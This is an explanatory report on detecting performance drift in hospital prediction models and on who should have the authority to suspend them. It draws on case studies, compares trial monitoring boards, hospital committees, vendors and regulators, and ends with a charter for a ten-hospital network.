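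The model itself is worth suspecting only after that. If its AUC has held steady but its predicted risks are too high or too low, it still ranks patients as well as before and probably needs only an adjustment. If the AUC has fallen within comparable groups of patients, the link between inputs and outcome may have changed. SHIFT, a method developed by Singh and colleagues, finds subgroups in which performance has declined, tests whether the decline came from a change in the patients or in their outcomes, and then looks for the variables responsible. An input that has shifted may not be the cause. When Kolla and colleagues rebuilt the Veterans Affairs model without the inputs they suspected, it drifted just as much.

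Investigating an alarm eventually requires reading individual records. In drug safety, according to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence*, an expert reads individual case reports early on to check for errors, duplicates and other explanations. This step should be quick, because it is meant to weed out signals that don't deserve more work, not to settle the cause. If a hospital's misses have doubled to 40 a month, a reviewer could read all 40 records, but about 20 of those patients would have been missed anyway. The reviewer therefore also needs a sample of missed cases from before the change, to avoid mistaking whatever has always made cases difficult for the new problem.

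### What the other hospitals can reveal

The coordinator can narrow down the cause by comparing hospitals. If performance declines at only one hospital, the cause is probably local, such as a faulty data feed or a new laboratory procedure. If it declines at every hospital at once, more likely causes are a model update, a new clinical guideline or a widespread change in patients, as happened during COVID-19.

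The comparison should use the dates when performance changed, not the dates of the alarms, because small hospitals take longer to raise an alarm. The last time the CUSUM was at zero gives a rough estimate of when the change began. In the invented series for kidney patients, the alarm came in month 9, but the chart had last been at zero in month 3, just before the miss rate rose. Each hospital can compare this date with a log of its software releases, new equipment and coding changes. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) examined one such change, a Boston hospital's switch to a new edition of diagnosis codes in October 2015. It examined the switch separately from trends in clinical practice, such as antibiotic use.

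If performance declines only at hospitals that share a device, this suggests the device is the cause. Suppose three hospitals with the same scanner each see 100 patients in a month and miss 33, 31 and 35 of them. Together they have 99 misses instead of the expected 60, a rise of 5.6 standard deviations, while the other seven hospitals have 143 instead of 140. This is strong evidence if the coordinator already had a list of which hospitals own which scanner. It is weaker if someone looked for a common feature after seeing the results, because there are 120 ways to choose three hospitals out of ten and any three will have something in common.

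Mammography equipment can affect how many women an AI recalls. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI would have recalled 10.9% of women whose mammograms came from a newer machine, compared with 6.3% for an older machine from the same manufacturer. In north-east Scotland, another product's recall rate roughly tripled at four mammography machines on different dates. Each jump coincided with an upgrade to that machine's software, while the AI had not changed and the first human reader's recall rate did not rise similarly. Because the upgrades happened on different dates, the cause was much clearer than if they had all happened at once.

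### A new test kit at Clalit

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, uses a model to predict which patients with chronic conditions will go into hospital within a year, so that nurses can contact those at highest risk first. Clalit trained the model in 2020 on data from January 2018 to January 2019. One of its 48 inputs is each patient's latest result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme whose level rises when tissue is damaged.

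In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in the distribution of LDH values. Investigators traced it to March, when Clalit had switched centrally to a new LDH testing kit. The distribution shifted gradually over 18 months, as one would expect if each patient kept a value from the old kit until their next blood test. During that time, two patients with the same amount of the enzyme could have different values in the model because of when they were last tested. Any correction therefore has to depend on which kit produced the value, rather than being the same for every patient.

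Noori and colleagues simulated the effect by running the model on past records every three months from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction. By 18 months, the uncorrected values would have changed the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%.

They present this as an example of how small shifts could cause clinically meaningful errors, but the simulated effect was slight. The simulation doesn't show whether predictions became less accurate or whether nurses would have called different patients. They acknowledge that the same kind of shift in a more influential input could have mattered more. The case is better evidence that monitoring inputs helps locate a cause. The alert identified the affected test within months, whereas the outcome the model predicts takes a year to observe.

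### Seven hospitals in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied both detection and repair, using records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at five academic and two community hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their model predicted death in hospital within two weeks from 91 inputs, such as laboratory tests.

In one study, researchers compared the model's outputs for two groups of patients and tested whether the distributions differed, which let them detect shifts without labels. They chose this method after trying several on artificial changes, such as random noise. To follow changes over time, they applied it to a moving 14-day window.

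| Change | Shift detected? | Effect on AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | No | Similar for men and women |
| Academic model used at community hospitals | No | |
| Community model used at academic hospitals | Yes | Down 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over |
| More sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | No | |
| Number of BNP and D-dimer tests at one hospital | Yes | Down 0.12 for respiratory diseases |
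| COVID-19 | Only in the moving window, in April 2020 | |

(Troponin and BNP are blood tests for heart problems, and D-dimer is a blood test for clots.)

The troponin result shows that not every new test causes problems. The difference between hospital types may have to do with the community hospitals' larger share of patients from nursing homes. But the academic hospitals also had more than twice as many admissions, so their model may have transferred better partly because it was trained on more data.

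The method can detect a shift without labels, but Subasri and colleagues needed labels to establish that a shift was harmful. Whether it appeared harmful also depended on the performance measure. When they applied the community model to academic hospitals, AUC for younger patients rose by 0.07, but a measure that gives more weight to correct predictions of death fell by 0.26.

To repair the model, the researchers tried transfer learning, in which a model trained at some hospitals gets further training at the hospital that will use it. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUC by 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Initial training on community hospitals alone raised it by 0.05 at those hospitals, but the results varied too much for the extra 0.01 to be meaningful. Adding more community data during the further training consistently made the model worse at academic hospitals.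 At one academic hospital, the model performed best when data from one particular other hospital was left out.

In a simulation of drift-triggered updating, the model trained on recent patients whenever the detector found a shift. This worked better than updating on a fixed schedule. The best version used the previous 60 days of data. Training for too long made the model forget what it had learned earlier.

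Drift-triggered updating reportedly raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with a model that never changed. That number is hard to believe and may be a misprint. Since an AUC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance, and the other gains in the study were about a tenth as large. The comparison is reasonable evidence that updating helped, but not of how much. The hospitals had also pooled their de-identified records for research. A network that can't do this would need federated training to build a shared model, although each hospital could still do the further training on its own records.

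### Five responses

If the cause is a faulty data feed, the hospital should repair it and leave the model unchanged. Otherwise, the hospital has five main options, which differ in how quickly they work and what can go wrong.

| Response | Speed | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | Immediate | Staff time for extra checks | More missed patients if the decline is real |
| Change the threshold | Days | More alerts, or more missed cases | The model may still rank patients badly |
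| Recalibrate at one hospital | Weeks or months | Local labels and testing | The adjustment may fit a temporary change |
| Retrain for all hospitals | Months | Data, testing and perhaps regulatory approval | Gains at some hospitals, losses at others |
| Suspend | Minutes or hours | Loss of the correct alerts | Patients whom only the model would have found |

Watching is reasonable when the change is small or the evidence is weak. Davis and colleagues caution in their review of open questions that a statistically significant change may be too small to matter to patients. In the German study, the shifts in calibration did not detectably change how useful the models were for decisions. In Bern, a CUSUM of the gap in AUC between men and women briefly rose to 0.231, just above its warning limit of 0.225. Each 18-day period included only about ten women, and Noori and colleagues think the small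 numbers probably caused the spike. But if the miss rate has doubled for everyone at a hospital in the imaginary network, each month of watching means 20 more missed patients.

Changing the threshold is a suitable response when a model still ranks patients well but its scores have shifted. In the British breast screening study, the AI ran silently at two London services, with thresholds set on data from about seven years earlier. After roughly two weeks, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Its AUC was as high as before, so the researchers changed the thresholds, aiming to bring its recall rate within two percentage points of the reader's. The AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, while the readers recalled 4.7% at both services, so only the first service met the target. The researchers used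 the recall rate in place of accuracy because follow-up results were not yet available, but lowering it can also mean missing more cancers. They expect threshold changes to be enough for moderate drift, but think that a major change in imaging may require retraining.

Recalibration changes the predicted risks themselves. In the study of surgery at Veterans Affairs hospitals, Davis and colleagues used a testing procedure to choose the mildest adequate correction. The options were to leave the model alone, shift all predictions up or down, shift them and also stretch or compress them, or fit a flexible curve. Over ten years, the mortality model was recalibrated twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. This stabilised calibration for mortality and pneumonia but didn't restore accuracy. For readmission, it restored both calibration and accuracy, but sensitivity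 dropped below its starting level, so the model missed a larger share of the patients who were readmitted.

These were national models, and a single hospital has far less data. A hospital with 100 cases a month can estimate the ratio of actual to predicted cases to within about 10% after one month. That is enough to shift all the predictions up or down, but not to fit a curve.

Retraining for all hospitals makes most sense when the link between inputs and outcomes has changed everywhere. Retraining brought uneven gains in Toronto, and regulation is another obstacle. Subasri and colleagues note that current rules don't clearly define which parts of a continually learning system may change after authorisation.

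Suspending the model is the fastest response, and it doesn't require knowing what caused the alarm. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. Across the 24 hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of inpatients fell by 35%. Even accurate alerts can be a burden when staff have no time to answer them. But a model that misses 40% of patients with a condition still finds 60%, and suspending it helps only if its alerts do more harm than good or if staff treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. Whoever decides whether to suspend a model needs an estimate of how many of the patients it finds would be found by staff without it.

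A hospital can also suspend only some of the alerts. In Bern, 16.5% of BEACON's alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside, so the unit stopped sending those to doctors. A temporary drop in performance may call for a similar restriction. At Mount Sinai in New York, the AUC of a model that predicts missed appointments fell by up to 0.084 from its usual 0.646 during severe weather. Retraining the model on a week of storm data would make little sense, but clinics could rely on it less until the weather improves.

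### Updates that help on average

An update can improve a model's overall performance but harm a subgroup. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% risk. Among the 100 with kidney disease, 20 have the outcome, so the model's predictions are right on average for them. Among the other 900, 135 have it, or 15%. The model predicted 200 cases and there were 155, so the hospital multiplies every prediction by 0.775. Everyone now has a predicted risk of 15.5%, which matches the overall rate and is nearly right for the 900. But it is too low for the kidney patients, and if their scores fall below the alert threshold, the model will no longer flag them.

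The larger group dominates the correction because it supplies most of the data. In the Veterans Affairs study, operations on men outnumbered those on women by ten to one, and updating the pneumonia model improved calibration more for men. For readmission, however, updates brought the gap in accuracy between men and women back to nearly its original size. Since the effect is hard to predict, hospitals should test an update on each tracked subgroup before using it. Singh and colleagues favour corrections aimed at the affected subgroup, which should change other patients' predictions less. But a small subgroup may have too few cases for a separate correction.

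### A new baseline after each update

An old baseline describes a model the hospital no longer uses, so keeping it causes the same problem as using the network's average at hospitals A and B. If the hospital has lowered its threshold and now misses fewer patients, the old chart can fail to flag a later decline. If it has instead raised the threshold and accepts more misses, the old chart will keep raising false alarms.

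*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that commercial mammography products get regular software updates. Each hospital should therefore record the model version with every monthly count and restart its chart when the version changes. It can set a provisional baseline by running the new version on last year's records, provided the developer didn't train it on those patients, and then replace that baseline with live results. Noori and colleagues suggest logging predictions in full for a period after a major update. These logs would also make an early alarm easier to investigate.

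Repairing a data feed does not change the model, so the hospital should keep the old baseline. A return to the old miss rate is the best sign that the repair worked.

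## Monitoring boards and the authority to stop a model

After an alarm, someone has to decide whether to keep the model running, and at many hospitals nobody clearly has that job. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists, informatics specialists and legal experts who work with medical AI. Most could describe a model that had failed, but people had usually found out by chance. One recalled a laboratory computer system (not an AI model) that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. A chief medical informatics officer said their medical centre had done no monitoring about five years earlier and had started with yearly checks. In the imaginary network, if the model's miss rate doubled at one hospital, it could miss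 240 additional patients before a yearly check.

The interviews suggest two reasons for this gap. Several professions help to run a model, but none takes responsibility for maintaining it. Hospitals also have a reason not to look for harm, because they may escape liability if they don't know about it. Owens and colleagues recruited interviewees through personal contacts, academic websites and recommendations, and all the interviewees did some academic research, so the study can't show how common the problem is. But if large academic centres have no structured plan, smaller hospitals probably don't have one either.

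Clinical trials face a similar problem, and for decades many have had a committee of outsiders monitor their results.

### How a monitoring board works in a trial

A data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) is an independent committee that reviews accumulating trial data and advises the sponsor (the company, university or agency responsible for the trial) whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2025) recommends that every board have at least one clinician who knows the disease and a statistician who knows how to monitor trials. Some boards also include an ethicist or a patient advocate. Members should be independent of the sponsor, and they declare any new connections at each meeting. Senior experts often have past links to the sponsor, and CTTI accepts minor ones if the member discloses them.

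The sponsor and the board agree on a charter before the first patient enrols. It sets out what the board will review, how often it will meet, who will attend, and what happens if the two sides disagree. Meetings have an open session, where the sponsor's trial leaders can discuss recruitment and data quality, and a closed session, where the board compares results between the treatment groups. The board can call an extra meeting or ask for another analysis without telling the sponsor.

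Interim results stay confidential because they can change people's behaviour. If doctors heard that a new drug was slightly ahead after 100 patients, some would refuse to let their next patient receive the old one, and the trial might never collect enough data to show whether the lead was real. CTTI therefore advises boards to put as little information as possible in their recommendations. Similarly, the committee that chose which trials to include in the BCG meta-analysis was not shown the results.

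A board's stopping guidelines set how strong the evidence should be at each review. A common version, which Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, is very strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. The limits below are for a trial with four equally spaced reviews and an overall false-positive rate of 5%.

| Share of the planned data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
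| p-value needed to stop | 0.00005 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.043 |

Early limits are strict because results from few patients are unstable, and stopping a trial too soon may leave the question unanswered. The early reviews barely tighten the final limit, which stays close to the usual 5%. Boards often use a less strict limit for harm than for benefit, since they need less proof to protect patients than to declare a treatment successful.

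These guidelines usually inform the board's decision without dictating it, and CTTI says the charter should state whether they are binding. A board may let a trial continue past a limit if follow-up has been short, or recommend stopping before the limit is reached if an unexpected side effect appears.

A DSMB can't stop a trial itself. It sends its advice to people with the authority to act on it, not to the staff who run the trial day to day. If the sponsor disagrees and the two can't reach a compromise, the sponsor decides, but it should then send its reasons and the board's written recommendation to the regulator and the ethics committees, which can stop the trial on their own.

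### What carries over to a deployed model

Independent monitoring is at least as useful after deployment as in a trial. A vendor loses money if hospitals suspend its product, and a hospital that championed a model may be slow to admit that it has failed. The conflict of interest is greatest when a hospital builds its own model, because it is then the developer, the user and the monitor. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* that such a hospital may in effect become the legal manufacturer.

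The practice of setting rules in advance also applies to monitoring models. After a bad month, people can always find a reason to discount the figures, such as a flu outbreak or a new group of junior doctors. Some of these reasons will be correct, but people who want to keep the model will look harder for them. If a limit was agreed on before launch, they at least have to write the reason down.

A trial's board reviews results from every site, which no single site can do. In the earlier example, each of the three hospitals with the same faulty scanner could see that its own misses had risen, but only someone with all ten sites' figures could see that the three had the scanner in common.

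Routine use lacks other features of a trial, most importantly the control group. If a new virus makes patients harder to diagnose, it affects both groups in a trial, and the difference between them still measures the treatment's effect. The board can compare a deployed model only with its own past performance, so it can't easily tell a worse model from sicker patients or a change in record-keeping. Hospitals can create a partial substitute for a control group by installing updates on different dates or keeping the old version running silently.

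A deployment also has no planned end, so the board can't use stopping limits based on the share of the final data collected so far. It needs a control chart such as a CUSUM.

Stopping a model also has different consequences from stopping a trial. When a trial's board halts enrolment, future patients receive standard care, which doctors considered reasonable when the trial began. A model in routine use is already part of standard care, and staff may have stopped looking in other ways for the patients it identifies. A trial's control group would show how many of these patients staff find without the model, but a board monitoring a model in routine use has to estimate that number.

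A trial's monitoring board usually advises one sponsor, but a deployed model involves a vendor, ten hospitals with separate contracts and perhaps a company that supplies the records system. Unless they agree beforehand who will respond to the board, each can wait for another to act.

Confidentiality mostly doesn't carry over. Hospitals have to see their own results, because only they can open the records and protect their patients. Staff who react to poor results can make a decline harder to measure, as in the simulations by Feng and colleagues, but it would be wrong to let them rely on a model that the board suspects is failing. Comparisons between named hospitals are better kept confidential, since hospitals that fear a public ranking may report fewer misses.

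### A board for a heart-surgery chatbot

Most AI medical devices reach hospitals without a trial that a board could oversee. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial.

*Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications* (Salini, Ajee and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial with a monitoring board at the Amrita Institute of Medical Sciences in Kochi, India. The trial will enrol 800 patients who have had coronary bypass surgery. Half will get standard care alone. The other half will also wear a heart monitor and use a chatbot that asks about their symptoms every day for about 24 days after they leave hospital. The system estimates each patient's risk and alerts a nurse, who decides what to do. About 10.7% of these patients usually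 return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days, and the researchers hope to halve that rate.

The DSMB will hold its first safety review once 15 participants have completed 30 days. It will recommend suspending the chatbot if it finds serious harm that the intervention probably caused, for instance if two or more patients die or nearly die because of delayed or inappropriate AI-guided triage. This review could detect only very frequent harm, because only about eight of the 15 participants will have used the chatbot. If the chatbot seriously harmed one user in 20, the chance of two or more cases among eight users would be only 6%.

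Further reviews follow when the trial has enrolled 25%, 50% and 75% of its patients. The researchers expect recruitment to take about 14 months, so these reviews will be about three and a half months apart. By the first, about 100 patients will have been assigned to the chatbot, and between five and 11 of them will probably return to hospital, depending on whether the chatbot works. That is too few to estimate how often it misses a patient in trouble.

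The protocol also defines an AI performance error, which many monitoring plans leave vague. An error occurs when the model gives no high-risk alert in the 48 hours before a serious complication or an unplanned readmission, or when it gives repeated high-risk alerts but the patient doesn't get worse and nobody finds a faulty device or a new diagnosis. Staff record possible errors on a standard form, and the board considers whether the cause was the model, the data or how people used the model.

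Both parts of the definition have weaknesses. The first includes readmissions for any reason, even ones that no symptom check could predict. The second could count a successful alert as an error, because a patient whom a nurse treats promptly may never deteriorate. The board will still be able to compare readmissions between the two groups, because that comparison doesn't depend on either part of the definition.

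The researchers will freeze the language model and its thresholds throughout the trial, and any change will need the ethics committee's approval. This removes one source of drift, but patients and clinical practice can still change. The trial takes place at one hospital, and its results are due in early 2028. For now, it is a useful example of how to write the rules, but it doesn't provide evidence that they work.

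### Daily checks in two app trials

Some faults need a much faster response than any board can give. In *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) describe two trials of phone apps whose algorithms kept learning while people used them. Oralytics encouraged 79 dental patients in Los Angeles to brush their teeth well, and MiWaves aimed to help 122 young adults use less cannabis. Twice a day, each algorithm decided whether to send the user a message.

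Before the trials, the teams listed possible problems and sorted them by severity. A red problem, such as sending someone far too many messages, harms the participant's experience or the value of the data, and staff have to fix it at once. A yellow problem stops the algorithm from learning or from choosing messages properly. A green problem is a gap in the documentation that could mislead whoever analyses the data later. Automated emails reported most faults, and staff checked their inboxes or a dashboard every day.

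The teams also chose fallbacks, which the software carries out automatically when something fails. Oralytics stored a backup schedule of messages on each phone. Its algorithm crashed twice, and each time participants got messages from that schedule until the developers restarted the algorithm the next day. If MiWaves could not choose a message normally, it sent one with 50% probability.

On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm still counted them as active, so one participant got the message choice intended for another. The developers fixed this within a day. Early in Oralytics, staff noticed that very few people had any messages scheduled. Another part of the software had sent blank schedules to some phones without waiting for the data, though the algorithm itself was working. The team fixed this on the next business day.

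A board that met every three months would have learned of these faults too late to help most of the people affected. MiWaves lasted from March to May 2024, and each participant took part for only 30 days.

The trials are weaker evidence about performance drift. The faults were crashes, missing data and mismatched lists, and Trella and colleagues exclude changes in the data's distribution from their definition of a yellow problem. The checks for an unreasonable number of messages found none in either trial, so nobody knows how well those checks would work. The stakes were also lower than in a hospital, where sending alerts at random would be unacceptable. A sepsis model would need a different fallback, such as a return to regular checks by nurses.

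The Oralytics team had to build its system quickly and used broad checks, which alerted staff to failures but often didn't show what had failed. The MiWaves team wrote more specific checks, which took longer but made faults easier to trace. After the computer ran short of memory twice during the trial, the team added a check that later caught another shortage.

### Committees inside hospitals

The people closest to a deployed model's faults are usually in the hospital. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a paper from Duke University, recommends that each hospital system have a governing committee for AI and two named owners for every tool, one who understands the clinical work and one who understands the technology. A separate team should oversee them, preferably with no members in common. The hospital should also keep a searchable list of its AI tools and the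 person accountable for each, and update it when someone leaves.

Before launch, the owners propose limits for drift and errors, and a plan for pausing the model. The plan includes a way to work without the model, so that switching it off doesn't leave a gap in care. The hospital chooses in advance who makes the final decision on safety.

Duke Health has added an AI flag to the system that staff already use to report safety incidents. When someone flags an incident, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI programme join the usual investigation with the tool's two owners. This avoids the expense of a second reporting system. But it depends on someone noticing the incident, and Joyce and colleagues acknowledge that patients often don't know that AI was involved in their care. Patients the model missed are especially hard to notice because it gave no alert to question.

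Another of their examples suggests that committees put more effort into approving tools than into monitoring them. At Bryan Health, five groups examine a proposed AI tool, each with its own set of 12 questions, but the organisation is still working out its criteria for monitoring tools after launch.

The paper draws on an expert workshop and conversations with hospitals, and one of its authors works in the Duke programme it describes. It doesn't measure whether hospitals with these committees find failures sooner. Even so, requiring named people directly addresses the gap that Owens and colleagues found.

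A hospital's committee can't see what is happening at other hospitals. The closest example of cross-site monitoring in the Duke paper is a registry run by the American College of Radiology, which collects outcome data on certain AI tools from many organisations. It reports back to each organisation and can reveal a general trend before any of them could detect it alone, but each hospital still has to decide how to respond. An independent board that reviewed one deployed model across many hospitals and could recommend suspending it would go further, so its design has to borrow from both trials and registries.

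### What regulators require and plan

Regulators have the legal power that boards lack, but most of their information comes from reports of individual incidents. In the United States, device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, generally within 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused. These rules work well for an infusion pump that stops. But a model expected to miss 20% of patients hasn't malfunctioned when it misses one, and no single case can show that the rate has risen to 40%.

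Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025) explain in *FDA Oversight* that the FDA designed its rules for devices that don't change. The FDA has since asked for advice on how to detect and handle drift (RAPS, *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*). Manufacturers replied that the existing quality-management rules are enough and opposed a new system of oversight (RAPS, *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*). AI is also among the FDA's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

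Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors have lobbied the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of devices that use generative AI. The groups argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Their argument is reasonable for testing before sale, but a vendor can't calculate a miss rate unless hospitals tell it which patients had the condition.

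The FDA's newest project is meant to collect such information. In November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, head of the nonprofit safety organisation ECRI, announced that ECRI had an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. He gave no timetable, budget or list of hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI (2026) confirmed the contract on 3 December. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, adds that a group of hospitals will supply 12 months of data, the results will appear on public dashboards, and recruitment runs until March 2027. If data collection begins when recruitment ends, a full year of data won't be ready before spring 2028.

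Yesil describes the project as nationwide monitoring in real time, but Schabacker described it more modestly, and ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help build the framework. The project could eventually let the FDA see how models perform across sites, but it doesn't give anyone new authority to suspend a model.

ECRI also runs a voluntary network for reporting problems with medical devices, which now accepts reports about AI. ECRI investigates the reports and shares its findings with the senders. As with Duke's flag, people are more likely to report a strange output than an alert that never came.

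European rules come closer to what drift detection needs. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to run a surveillance system for each device and to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. They must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk, and must specify in advance how they will test for such an increase. Great Britain introduced similar surveillance rules in June 2025. A rise in missed patients could fall under these duties, but the manufacturer depends on hospitals to count the missed patients.

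The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires organisations that use high-risk AI to monitor it and to suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health or safety. These duties did not yet apply to AI in medical devices in late 2026, so a hospital that wants a clear rule about who suspends a model has to write its own.

### Comparing the four designs

The table gives rough times for acting on a decline that a chart has already detected.

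| Who decides | Information | Time to act | Power to stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital committee | All records at one hospital | Hours, if it has named someone to decide | Can switch it off at that hospital |
| Vendor | Software and versions everywhere, but outcomes only if hospitals share them | Hours or days | Can reverse an update or withdraw the product |
| Cross-site board | Summaries from all ten hospitals | Days for an urgent meeting, otherwise up to three months | Can only recommend, unless a contract gives it more |
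| Regulator | Incident reports and manufacturers' files from a whole country | Weeks or months | Can order a correction or removal from the market |

None of the four has both information from many sites and the ability to respond quickly. A vendor comes closest when the problem is a faulty update, and it can see trends across sites through services such as FAMOS, but it has a financial interest in the conclusion. A hospital can act fastest, but it may mistake a fault in the model for a local problem and leave nine other hospitals exposed to it.

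A board's main weakness is speed. If it meets every three months, an alarm waits six weeks on average for the next meeting. In that time, a doubled miss rate at one hospital leads to 30 additional missed patients, or 60 if the alarm comes just after a meeting. The board therefore shouldn't be the first to respond. Each hospital can suspend its own model immediately, while the board meets at short notice only if the evidence is strong or the problem may affect several hospitals. Its regular meetings can then deal with slower questions, such as whether a baseline is still right or whether one hospital keeps explaining away its alarms.

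It is fair to object that a board takes up staff time, but hospitals can keep this manageable by sharing one. If five members each spend two days on every quarterly review, that is 40 working days a year, or four for each hospital. Preparing the figures will probably take longer, but the network needs them with or without a board. A larger difficulty is that hospitals use too many models to have a separate board for each. CTTI notes that one trial board sometimes oversees several related trials, and a network could do the same with related models.

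Monitoring boards could also be reserved for the riskiest models. The FDA's recent discussion paper on generative AI ranks devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this general approach but asks for refinements. By that standard, a board should oversee a model that flags sepsis but not one that predicts missed appointments.

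A monitoring board has no legal power over a hospital or a vendor. A DSMB has no legal power either. Its influence comes from the rule that a sponsor must explain to regulators and ethics committees why it rejected the DSMB's advice. A network can create a similar rule by contract, requiring a hospital that rejects the board's advice to give its own directors written reasons. This is weaker than a legal order but much stronger than advice that requires no response.

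A board could even weaken local responsibility for the model if hospital staff assume that outsiders are now watching it for them, so a network shouldn't set one up until every hospital has named its own owners for the model. Once they have, a board seems worthwhile for a high-risk model at ten hospitals. At a single hospital, an independent reviewer on the existing committee would provide much of the benefit, because there are no other sites to compare.

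### A model charter for ten hospitals

Health Data Management distinguishes three powers that a hospital should assign before it uses an AI device: to override it immediately, to suspend it across a unit, and to decide when it is safe to restart. The charter below keeps these powers separate and adds a network level.

The CUSUM chart that tests for a doubling of the miss rate has two alarm levels. When one hospital's chart reaches 6.9, that hospital investigates. The board gets involved at 9.9, about nine days later if the miss rate has really doubled, or sooner if several hospitals decline together. A hospital with a different baseline keeps the same limits but changes how much each miss adds to its chart.

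An alarm requires people to make a decision but doesn't switch the model off automatically, because the cause may be a change in record-keeping. Technical faults are an exception. If the model gives the wrong scores for the file of invented patients, there is no reason to keep sending its alerts.

Suspending the model everywhere requires more agreement than suspending it at one hospital, because a mistake does more harm. Suspending a working model for a week would lose about 187 correct alerts across the network. If an update caused the problem, restoring the previous version is usually better than having no model.

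| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Members | Two clinicians, a statistician, a specialist in hospital data and a patient representative. None works for the vendor or any of the ten hospitals. Members declare their interests at every meeting. |
| What each hospital sees | Its own records, charts and subgroup results, and the network average. |
| What the coordinator sees | Each hospital's monthly totals and weekly chart value, and subgroup totals for the whole network. No patient records. |
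| What the board sees | Everything the coordinator sees, with hospitals named, in closed session. It may ask for further analyses. |
| What the vendor sees | Network totals. After an alarm, also the results of any hospital that agrees. |
| Review dates | One month after launch, then every January, April, July and October. The coordinator sends a short report every month. |
| First alarm | One hospital's chart reaches 6.9. The hospital starts its checks that day and decides within two working days whether to suspend the model. |
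| Second alarm | One hospital's chart reaches 9.9, the sum of all ten reaches 23.7, or a network-wide subgroup chart reaches 10.8. The board meets within three working days. |
| Technical faults | If the data feed fails or the test file gives wrong scores, the software stops sending alerts and notifies both owners. Staff switch to the substitute procedure. |
| Who may suspend at one hospital | The model's clinical owner or the senior doctor on duty, at any time and without asking the board. Any clinician may override a single alert. |
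| Who may suspend everywhere | The ten medical directors, by majority vote after the board's advice. In an emergency, the board's chair and one clinician member may do it together for up to seven days. |
| During a suspension | The model keeps running silently if this is safe, so that the charts continue. |
| Who may restart at one hospital | The clinical owner and the coordinator's statistician together, after the hospital has found the cause and tested the repair on all five subgroups. The vendor may not restart it. |
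| Who may restart everywhere | The medical directors, after the board has reviewed the repair. Two hospitals restart first. The others wait until those two have confirmed outcomes for 100 patients with the condition, which takes at least two weeks. |
| Disagreements | A hospital that rejects the board's advice replies in writing within five working days. Its directors receive both documents, and so does the regulator if patients may be at risk. |
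| Changes to the charter | The board and the medical directors must both agree. Nobody may change an alarm limit while an alarm is open. |
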